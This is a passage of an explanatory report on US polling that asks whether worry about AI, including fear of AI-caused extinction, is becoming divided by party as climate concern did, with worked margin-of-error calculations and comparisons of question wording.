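# Survey evidence on whether concern about AI risk follows climate concern and party

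## What it means for an issue to divide by party, and how far climate has done so

In the United States, most Democrats worry a great deal about climate change and very few Republicans do. Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is newer. Some people fear for jobs or dislike the spread of AI through daily life. Others fear an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI. Climate is a useful comparison for considering whether these worries will also come to divide by party, because it too began as a technical subject that scientists raised, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans at first felt much the same about it.

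The *party gap* on a question is the share of Democrats who give a particular answer minus the share of Republicans who do, in percentage points. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans worry about something, the gap is +15; if the figures were reversed, it would be −15. A positive gap on a question about worry means Democrats worry more, as they do about climate. *Sorting* is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party or ideology. A view is *cross-partisan* when similar shares of both parties hold it, whether that share is 10% or 90%. *Issue alignment* is how well a person's view on one issue predicts their view on another.

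The overall level of worry in a country and the gap in worry between its parties can each grow without the other. The two invented countries below, each half Democratic and half Republican, show how.

| | Democrats worried | Republicans worried | Whole country | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, year 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Country A, year 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Country B, year 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
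| Country B, year 10 | 50% | 10% | 30% | +40 |

The national figure alone would not reveal the change in Country B. That change could have happened without anybody changing their mind about the issue. If 20 of every 100 Republicans, all of them worried, became Democrats, and 20 of every 100 Democrats, all of them unworried, became Republicans, the result would be the same 50% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans worried. Polls that question a new sample each time cannot distinguish such switching from persuasion. Switching may matter a good deal in practice. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) cites research by Baldassarri and Gelman which found that changes in American opinion owed more to voters re-sorting their party labels than to voters making their views on different issues more consistent.

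### The climate gap today

The polling firm Gallup has asked Americans about global warming since 1989. Its interviewers read out a list of environmental problems and ask "how much do you personally worry about" each one, with the possible answers "a great deal", "a fair amount", "only a little" and "not at all". When Gallup (2025) asked 1,002 adults about "global warming or climate change" in March 2025, 70% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 8% of Republicans said they worried a great deal. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 62 points. Including those who worried a fair amount raises the figures to 95% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans, a gap of 69 points.

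The other problems on the list give a sense of scale.

| Worry "a great deal" about, March 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of drinking water | 63% | 44% | +19 |
| Loss of tropical rain forests | 50% | 24% | +26 |
| Pollution of rivers, lakes and reservoirs | 63% | 35% | +28 |
| Management of waste | 55% | 24% | +31 |
| Extinction of plant and animal species | 55% | 20% | +35 |
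| Air pollution | 57% | 21% | +36 |
| Global warming or climate change | 70% | 8% | +62 |

Democrats worry more than Republicans about every environmental problem here, even polluted drinking water, which is not usually seen as a partisan issue. A gap of about 20 points is therefore ordinary for an environmental problem, and the gap on climate is much larger. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, based on a poll of 2–18 March 2026, reports that 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, a record low, even as the national share rose to 44%.

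Other pollsters ask different questions and find somewhat smaller but still very large gaps. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. In March 2026, 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said that climate change was harming people in the country a great deal or quite a bit (a 46-point gap), and 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said that the federal government was doing too little about it (a 56-point gap). In a separate survey of 5,103 adults on 20–26 April (Pew Research Center, 2026), 63% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans said that climate change was "a very big problem" for the country today (a 49-point gap).

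Two other findings from Kennedy and Pula suggest that climate opinion does not divide entirely by party. Majorities of both parties support US participation in international climate efforts, though support is 38 points higher among Democrats (92%) than Republicans (54%). Republicans also differ by age, with 48% of those under 30 saying the government is doing too little on climate, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

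The parties are about as far apart on climate as a voting issue. In November 2025, *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a long-running survey by George Mason University and Yale, found that 35% of registered voters considered global warming "very important" to their vote in the 2026 congressional elections. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports that this group included 65% of liberal Democrats, 56% of moderate and conservative Democrats, 15% of liberal and moderate Republicans, and 4% of conservative Republicans. Ideology divides Democrats by 9 points and Republicans by 11, but the gap between the two middle groups is 41 points.

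### Who answers the polls

Gallup and Pew recruit respondents differently, which matters more for AI than for climate because the party gaps on AI are smaller. Gallup calls random phone numbers and interviews about 1,000 new people for each poll. Pew uses a *probability panel*, a standing group recruited by random sampling, so that nearly everyone in the population has some chance of being chosen. Panel members answer repeated surveys, mostly online. An *opt-in panel* consists of volunteers, and the pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

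Some surveys combine probability and opt-in samples. EPIC (2025), the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, drew part of its sample of 3,154 adults from AmeriSpeak, a probability panel, and the rest from the survey company Dynata, with quotas for age, race and ethnicity, gender and education. Quotas and weights correct only the imbalances that the pollster measures. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which would be more of a problem in a poll about AI than in one about rivers.

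Pollsters also differ in whom they count as partisans. *Leaners* are independents who say, when pressed, that they lean to one party. Pew counts them with that party, while Gallup's climate tables show independents as a separate group. Leaners tend to hold milder views than people who claim a party outright, so counting them as partisans usually narrows the gap between the parties. Gallup's and Pew's party gaps are therefore not directly comparable, because the groups differ.

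Sampling error is larger for the gap between two parties than for either party's figure. In April 2026 the AP-NORC Center (2026), a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,596 adults. Its margin of error was ±2.6 points for the whole sample, ±3.8 for Democrats and ±4.3 for Republicans, including independents who lean toward each party. For two independent groups, the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which in this poll is √(3.8² + 4.3²), or about 5.7 points. The margin on a *change* in the gap between two such polls is about 8 points. A 60-point gap is far larger than these margins, but a five-point gap could come from sampling error alone.

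### How the gap opened

Concern about climate did not always divide by party. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 on six environmental problems, including global warming. In 1990 she found "virtually no difference" in worry between Democrats, independents and Republicans. By 2000 Republicans had begun to diverge from the other two groups, and by 2010 the gap was clear on all six problems and widest on global warming.

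Guber also added the six answers into a scale of environmental concern from 0 to 18 and tested how well party, ideology and demographic traits predicted a person's score. Together, these factors explained 2% of the variation in 1990, 5% in 2000 and 16% in 2010, which still left most of the variation between people unexplained. With everything else equal, the predicted gap between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat grew from 1.0 point in 1990 to 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

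People seem to have divided over environmental policy before they divided over how much they worried about the environment. Guber cites a 1998 article by Klineberg and colleagues, who found that liberals and conservatives worried about the environment about equally and disagreed only when a question involved government spending or taxes. Policy questions alone would therefore have made the public look more divided over the environment than it was at the time.

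The best year-by-year account of the following decade comes from McCright and Dunlap, who used ten annual Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Gallup asked when the effects of global warming would begin. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said they had already begun. By 2010 the shares were 70% and 29%, so the gap had grown from 11 points to 41. Republicans accounted for about two-thirds of the widening, and much of their decline came late, from 42% in 2008 to 29% in 2010. McCright and Dunlap also found that the tie between party and opinion grew stronger over the decade on all four of their measures, including worry, after controlling for factors such as education, income, race and religiosity.

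Over the whole decade, the gap on "already begun" was also wider among college graduates (34 points) than among people without a degree (19 points). Better-informed people were, if anything, further apart, which fits the usual explanation that people learned what their own side believed from party leaders and the media they trusted.

After 2016, the change came mostly from Democrats. In Gallup's surveys, the average share of Democrats worried about climate change rose from 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% since 2017, while the Republican share fell from 15% to 11%. Republican worry was already low, so it had little room to fall further.

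| Question | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 2001 to 2010 | 60% to 70% | 49% to 29% | +11 to +41 | McCright and Dunlap |
| Worry a great deal | 2009–2016 average to average since 2017 | 49% to 69% | 15% to 11% | +34 to +58 | Gallup |
| Warming is due more to human activities | 2001 to 2026 | 72% to 90% | 52% to 28% | +20 to +62 | Gallup |
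| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 2016 to 2026 | 66% to 75% | 20% to 21% | +46 to +54 | Kennedy and Pula |

Views on climate change shifted largely at different times in the two parties. In 2001, most Republicans still attributed warming to human activity. Republican concern fell during the 2000s, especially around 2009, while Democratic concern rose after 2016.

Almost none of this shows in the national figure. In Gallup's surveys, 40% of Americans worried a great deal in April 2000 and 40% did in March 2025, much as in Country B. The comparison is a little rough, because the question referred to the "greenhouse effect" until 2009 and Gallup has changed the wording since, but a change of label could not plausibly produce a 62-point gap.

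### Three tests for AI

Climate's record suggests three things to look for in polls about AI.

One measure of how far an issue divides by party is the size of the gap between the parties. On most of the questions above, the climate gap in 2025 and 2026 is between 45 and 62 points. A similar gap on AI would mean that it had become an issue like climate. A gap of 20 points would make it more like drinking water, and a gap of five might be sampling error. The comparison has to be between similar questions, so worry about AI should be compared with worry about climate, and views on AI policy with views on climate policy.

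The size of the gap between parties can mislead if it is measured only once. In 2001, 11 points separated the parties on whether warming had begun, and an observer could easily have concluded that the issue was safe from party politics. We therefore also need to know the gap's direction and whether it is growing, which requires asking the same question several times of samples drawn in the same way. Direction matters because a gap can reverse, as it had by 2026 in Pew's repeated question on AI. It also matters which party moved, since Democrats becoming more alarmed is a different change from Republicans becoming less alarmed, even if both open a gap.

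The last test is issue alignment, meaning whether the same people tend to worry about both AI and climate. Party figures alone cannot show this. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 70% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans worried about climate. Suppose that the two parties are the same size and that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans worry about AI. If party is the only link between the two worries, 58% of the people who worry about climate also worry about AI, against 45% of everyone else. If AI worry instead depends only on climate worry, the figures are 70% and 37%. The party gap on AI is 20 points in both cases, so telling them apart requires a survey that asks the same respondents both questions.

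## Questions asked repeatedly since 2021

The party gap on AI depends heavily on what a pollster asks. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026), a polling firm with a large opt-in US panel, asked 1,099 adult citizens to select from a list all the feelings they had about advances in AI. Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to choose "skeptical" (45% to 30%), 9 points more likely to choose "concerned" (54% to 45%), and no more likely to choose "excited" (16% each). If one pollster had asked only about excitement in 2023 and another only about scepticism in 2026, a party divide would have seemed to emerge even if nobody had changed their mind.

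Repeating a question word for word removes that problem and also makes trends less sensitive to flaws in the sample. If a panel always contains too many people who are comfortable with computers, every reading will understate worry about AI, but by roughly the same amount, so the change between readings can still be about right. This benefit disappears if the pollster changes the wording or how it recruits people.

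Few survey series track opinion on AI over time. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on the subject capture only a single moment. Three pollsters have published repeated results that can be compared by party: Pew since 2021, and YouGov and Fox News since 2023.

### Pew's question on AI in daily life

Pew's series measures *general AI concern*, meaning worry about AI's growing role in life or society with no particular harm named. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center (2026). Each party includes people who lean toward it.

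| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | +7 |

The question's wording has been the same only since December 2022. According to the question-by-question results from Pew Research Center (2026), the 2021 version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with an explanation that these learn tasks that humans typically do. The change probably made little difference, because the figure for each party was the same under both wordings.

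Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, so the gap between them barely changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey began, and chatbots became widely known during these months. This period resembles Country A, where both parties grew more worried together. After 2023, the national figure stayed between 50% and 52%, but the gap moved by 20 points, from −13 to +7, which is closer to Country B.

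That is a fast change. The gap on whether global warming had begun took nine years to widen by 30 points. The AI gap is still small, however, at 7 points. It is less than half the gap on polluted drinking water and far smaller than the gap on climate.

After 2023, the share who were mainly concerned rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 points among Republicans. The share of Republicans who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 9% to 10%. Among Democrats, 9% were more excited than concerned in 2026, so enthusiasm for AI is about equally rare in both parties. The parties differ in that more Democrats are mainly concerned and more Republicans have mixed feelings. On climate, by contrast, about three-quarters of Republicans worry only a little or not at all.

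Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change over those years among moderate and conservative Democrats, or among moderate and liberal Republicans. Ideology divided Democrats on this question by 2026 but not in 2023, when liberal Democrats were almost exactly as concerned as their party as a whole (46%). People at the ends of the political spectrum usually follow politics most closely, so this pattern would be expected if Americans were learning what their own side thinks about AI, though it does not prove that they are.

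Age may account for part of the Democratic rise. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the first time a majority had been. Most of the increase among older Americans had come by 2023, but concern among young adults kept rising. Because young adults lean Democratic, this would raise the Democratic figure more than the Republican one, but it would not make conservative Republicans less concerned.

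### Pew's question on jobs

In August 2024 and June 2026, Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In each survey, the people who answered this question also answered the one about daily life.

| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | August 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| More concerned than excited | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |
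| AI will lead to fewer jobs | August 2024 | 58% | 70% | −12 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | June 2026 | 75% | 68% | +7 |

The gap on jobs also reversed and happened to reach the same size, but almost all of this change came from Democrats, who moved by 17 points while Republicans moved by 2. Republicans had become less likely to say they were mainly concerned about AI, yet more than two-thirds still expected it to destroy jobs.

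The national figure rose from 64% to 71%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a larger increase over a shorter time when it asked whether AI would decrease or increase the number of job opportunities for people. The share expecting a decrease rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pessimism about jobs has clearly grown, whatever its exact level, and in Pew's data the growth is among Democrats.

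### Whether seven points is more than sampling error

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the figures needed to check the June 2026 gap. The survey had 3,488 respondents, of whom 1,826 were Democrats or leaned Democratic and 1,513 were Republicans or leaned Republican. In a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a share near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

This comes to ±2.3 points for the Democrats and ±2.5 for the Republicans. Pew's published margins are wider, at ±2.6 and ±2.8, because Pew weights its respondents. When some people's answers count for more than others', a sample is less precise than its size suggests. The *design effect* measures this loss as the square of the ratio between the actual margin and the margin for a simple random sample of the same size. It is about 1.3 for Democrats and 1.2 for Republicans. Pew's 1,826 Democrats therefore give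 about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,400 people, and its 1,513 Republicans about the same as one of 1,200.

The margin on the gap combines the two published margins:

√(2.6² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.8 points

The 95% range for the gap is thus about 3 to 11 points, so Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in June 2026. Rounding does not change this conclusion, since the gap between the unrounded versions of 56% and 49% would be at least 6 points. The conclusion would also hold if the sample were less efficient. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Applying that figure to Pew's two groups would widen the margin of error on the gap to 4.4 points, still well below the 7-point gap.

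There is strong evidence that the gap has grown over three years, but only weak evidence that it grew in the last one. The gap has moved by 20 points since 2023, and the margin on that change is roughly 5.4 points if the 2023 survey was about as precise as the 2026 one. The latest change was from +1 to +7. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) used a larger survey of 5,023 adults, which implies a margin of about 3.2 points on that year's gap. Combined with the 2026 margin, this gives a margin of about 5 points on the change. The measured change was 6 points, but rounding could have turned a true change of 4 into 6. Some panel members probably answered in both years, which would make the comparison a little more precise. Still, these two readings alone are not enough to conclude that the gap will keep widening.

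Estimates of sampling error also assume that the people who respond resemble those who do not. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. Pew corrects for some of the likely differences by weighting for party, 2024 vote, frequency of internet use and other factors. Any remaining bias could affect the 7-point gap, but it would have to change from year to year, and in opposite directions for the two parties, to produce the 20-point movement.

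### YouGov's question on the end of humanity

General concern about AI could grow for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as bad customer service. Since 2023 YouGov has repeatedly asked specifically how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question on 3 April 2023, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In November of that year, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults and got slightly lower figures. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a poll of 1,110 adults from late 2024. Its wording matches YouGov's, so it is probably part of the same series. YouGov (2025) reports two results from 2025. The table combines respondents who were very or somewhat concerned.

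| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

Concern about extinction fell by about 10 points after the spring of 2023 and had recovered by the spring of 2026. Pew's national figure, by contrast, was as high in August 2024 as in 2023, so the two questions seem to measure different worries.

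By September 2026 liberals and conservatives had come apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares them at the two ends of the period:

| | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives concerned | 45% | 44% | −1 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 | +17 | +20 |

This gap is between liberals and conservatives, so it is not directly comparable with Pew's gap between the parties. Many Democrats are not liberals, and the ideological gap is usually wider than the party gap.

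YouGov's party figures on related questions also changed direction, though later than Pew's. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to name up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose robots or AI, a gap of −6. (56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, which left many Democrats with fewer picks for anything else.) In the same poll, 43% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats felt negative about AI in general. In early 2026, YouGov asked about *any* technology ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September 2026 (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of +24.

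These gaps do not form a series because the questions differ, and most of the gaps are within sampling error. A typical YouGov poll has far fewer partisans than a Pew survey and a larger design effect, which can be estimated as one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation (when the weights average one). For the poll of March and April 2026, that is 1 + 0.809², or about 1.65. The sample included 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the margin of error on a party gap is almost 10 points. The 9-point gap on feeling "concerned" in that poll could therefore be due to chance. A 24-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and so is the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives if the September sample was the usual size.

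### The Fox News trend

In a poll on 12–15 December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the survey. They drew 1,001 people at random from a national voter file and reached most of them by phone, so the sample did not rely on volunteers from an online panel.

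Worry rose by 13 points among liberals, 10 among Democrats and 11 among independents. It also rose by 13 points among voters under 30, which fits Pew's finding on age. Fox's list of groups with notable increases does not include Republicans or conservatives. If Democrats and Republicans each made up about 43% of the sample in both years, and independents the remaining 14%, a total rise of 7 points implies a rise of roughly 3 points among Republicans. A change that small, in either direction, could easily be sampling error.

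The gap therefore probably moved about 7 points in the Democratic direction over two years. Pew's gap moved by 14 points between the summer of 2023 and June 2025. Partisanship may not explain all of this, because Fox found that worry grew as much among independents, who have the least reason to follow either party, as among Democrats.

### Why the series disagree about conservatives

The pollsters found similar increases in concern on the left, with rises of 18 points among liberal Democrats in Pew's surveys, 19 among liberals in YouGov's, and 13 over a shorter period in Fox's. Their results differ on the right, where concern fell by 14 points among Pew's conservative Republicans, ended where it started among YouGov's conservatives, and may have risen slightly among Fox's Republicans.

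The form of the questions seems the most likely reason. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas YouGov and Fox ask only how concerned or worried they are. A conservative who was worried about AI in 2023 and has since found it useful at work, without worrying any less, may move from "more concerned than excited" to "equally concerned and excited" on Pew's question but would give YouGov or Fox the same answer as before. Pew's results support this explanation. Republicans did move mostly into the "equally" category, and they hardly moved on Pew's question about jobs, which doesn't ask them to weigh worry against excitement.

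The jobs result also counts against the explanation that YouGov's conservatives look steady because its panel is opt-in, while Pew's is a probability panel. Over the same two years, Republicans' answers within Pew's own panel changed on one question but not on the other, so a difference in recruitment is not needed to explain the steadiness. Recruitment could still affect the level of worry that YouGov finds.

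Timing is harder to rule out. Pew's last survey was in June 2026 and YouGov's in September. In between, the idea that AI systems might escape human control became much more prominent. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), reporting an October poll by AP-NORC, describes it as a more pressing concern than before and notes that even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats in that poll said AI was developing too fast. Conservatives' fear of extinction was at the same level in 2026 as in 2023, but it may well have fallen and risen again in between, and news of this kind could have caused the rise. YouGov's national figure dropped to 36% in late 2024, and conservatives probably contributed to that drop.

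The setting of YouGov's question also changed. YouGov published the 2023 readings as single questions put to US adults. In spring 2026, it asked the question near the end of a long survey of adult citizens, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance, weapons and AI consciousness. Those earlier questions might have made people more worried about extinction, or made it seem far-fetched by comparison. Either effect would influence liberals and conservatives alike unless the two groups react to such lists differently, so it better explains small changes in the national figure than a 20-point change in the gap.

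In all these polls, people changing party could also look like people changing their minds. The parties are close in size, at 52% Democratic and 48% Republican in Pew Research Center (2026), so switching can be treated as a roughly one-for-one exchange. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were mainly concerned. For those shares to reach 49% and 56% with no change of opinion, 10 of every 100 Republicans, all concerned, would have had to trade places with 10 of every 100 Democrats, none concerned. Real switchers would be more mixed. If three-quarters of the departing Republicans and a quarter of the departing Democrats were concerned, 20 of every 100 people in each party would have had to switch in three years. Switching on that scale is implausible, although a smaller amount may have added a few points to the trend.

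Ideological labels are looser than party labels, so YouGov's comparison is more vulnerable to people changing how they describe themselves. Liberals unconcerned about AI might have begun to call themselves moderates, which would raise the liberal figure without lowering the conservative one. Interviewing the same people again would show how often this happened. The Annenberg Public Policy Center does this, and kept 93% of its respondents between early 2026 and that summer. Pew could do it too, since it surveys a standing panel, but its published trends compare whole groups from one year to the next.

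## Polls about AI catastrophe, and how wording changes the party gap

Most polls about AI catastrophe have been run only once. Pollsters have described the danger in many ways, and comparing their results gives some idea of how much of a party gap comes from the question's wording.

### 2023, when Trump voters worried more

In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). According to Business Insider, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. Among evangelical Christians, 32% agreed strongly, compared with 24% of other respondents.

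People who voted for neither Trump nor Biden seem to have been less worried than either candidate's voters. If two-thirds of the respondents had voted for Trump or Biden, in equal numbers, then 65% of those voters agreed, and only about 53% of everyone else could have agreed for the total to be 61%. Many of them may have had no opinion. The gap between the two candidates' voters leaves these people out, so it describes the more politically engaged part of the public.

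Two months later, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Even a person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can agree that it "could eventually" happen. In the same poll, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, which leaves little room for the parties to differ.

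Even in 2023, the size of the party gap varied with the question, though none of these three polls found Democrats more worried than Republicans. The gap was about zero in the institute's poll, −10 in the Reuters poll and −13 on general concern that summer, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026).

### Party gaps in 2026

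By 2026 the gap had reversed in every poll below. The London research firm Public First conducted Politico's poll, and the figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports the AP-NORC poll but gives only approximate party shares. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. The question on pace comes from YouGov (2026), and its sample size comes from The Economist/YouGov (2026).

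| Pollster and dates (2026) | Respondents | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18 February–1 March | 2,177 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | +11 |
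| YouGov, 18–21 September | Adult citizens, opt-in panel | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AP-NORC, autumn | Adults, probability panel | AI is developing too fast | about three-quarters | about half | over +20 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, probability panel | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |

Politico sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote, so its two groups are Kamala Harris's voters and Trump's voters rather than Democrats and Republicans.

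The party gaps on extinction or the destruction of humanity are 9, 11 and 16 points, compared with Gallup's gaps of 19 points on polluted drinking water and 62 on climate. The 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ipsos asked only half of its sample several of the questions, but even if extinction was one of them, and only 30% of those people identified with each party, the margin of error on the gap would be about 6.5 points.

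Politico and YouGov polled within a few days of each other in September, but the party gaps they found differ by 13 points. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in a week. Sampling error could explain some of the difference, but they also asked about different things and counted different answers.

### Concern and probability

The same person can give very different answers to a question about concern and a question about probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible, and still deny that extinction is likely. Others probably hear "how concerned are you about the possibility" as a question about how bad extinction would be, and so say "very concerned".

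The national figures differ enormously as a result.

| Answer | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, September 2026 |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
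| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, September 2026 |

The top figure, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. It is far higher than YouGov's figures on similar questions earlier in the year, 41% for any technology and 45% for AI. Part of the difference may come from how people answered. Quinnipiac normally has live interviewers call random phone numbers, as it did for Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and only 2% of its September respondents gave no opinion. In YouGov's online poll on technology, 14% did not say whether they were concerned. Excluding them raises YouGov's 41% only to 48%, so most of the difference must have other causes. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to accept than YouGov's wording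 about a technology that "will cause" the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's poll also followed weeks of news about warnings from AI researchers.

Wording affects the level of worry more clearly than it affects the party gap. The gap was +9 points when YouGov asked about concern that a technology would end the human race. When polls asked about the probability of disaster, the gap was 0, 9 or 11 points in Politico's poll, depending on which answers are combined, and 16 points in the ABC poll. These results don't show that asking about concern rather than probability reliably narrows or widens the gap.

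People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not necessarily treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% chose AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not choose AI, so only about 2% did both, or roughly 1 in 14 of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who chose AI were presumably concerned about jobs or some other harm.

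A person asked to choose only two issues might worry about AI and still put the cost of living and health care ahead of it. But if more than a quarter of voters firmly believed that their families would probably die because of AI, surely far more than 2% would make it a priority. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Many people who answer "likely" may be expressing a general dislike or distrust of AI more than a forecast. Opinions held so loosely could change quickly, and so could a party gap in them.

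### Strong answers and weaker ones

Politico's poll offered several levels of risk, so the party gap depends on where the line falls. Adding up the shares that The Blaze reports gives this:

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Everyone | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Significant or higher | 37% | 43% | 34% | +9 |
| Moderate or higher | 63% | 72% | 61% | +11 |

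Each sum could be off by a point or so because of rounding. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, stressed how closely the two sides agreed, and the left-leaning Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also reported little difference. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI could destroy humanity one day. These accounts are accurate, but the groups agree most closely on the answers "almost certain", where they tie, and "moderate", which 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters chose. They differ mainly on "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

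The gaps of 9 and 11 points are probably real. If Politico reached about 650 voters on each side, each gap would have a margin of error of a little over 5 points with simple random samples, or between 7 and 7.5 points with a design effect of 2.

Some change in the gap from one cutoff to another is simple arithmetic. Suppose that people's sense of the risk follows a bell curve in each party, that the two curves are equally wide, and that the Democratic curve sits *d* standard deviations higher. If a share *R* of Republicans falls above some cutoff, the share of Democrats above it is

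*D* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*R*) + *d*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. Take *d* = 0.3. At a cutoff that 50% of Republicans pass, 62% of Democrats pass it, a gap of 12 points. At a stricter cutoff that 10% of Republicans pass, 16% of Democrats do, and the gap is 6. At one that only 2% of Republicans pass, the gap is 2. The parties differ by the same amount throughout, but the gap shrinks because so few people in either party give the strong answer.

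This explains why a poll that counts only extreme answers will tend to find a small gap, but not why Politico found a tie on "almost certain". The formula gives *d* = 0.30 at "moderate or higher" and 0.24 at "significant or higher". With either value, if 17% of Trump voters said "almost certain", about 24% to 26% of Harris voters should have said so too. Only 17% did, and the shortfall is larger than the likely sampling error.

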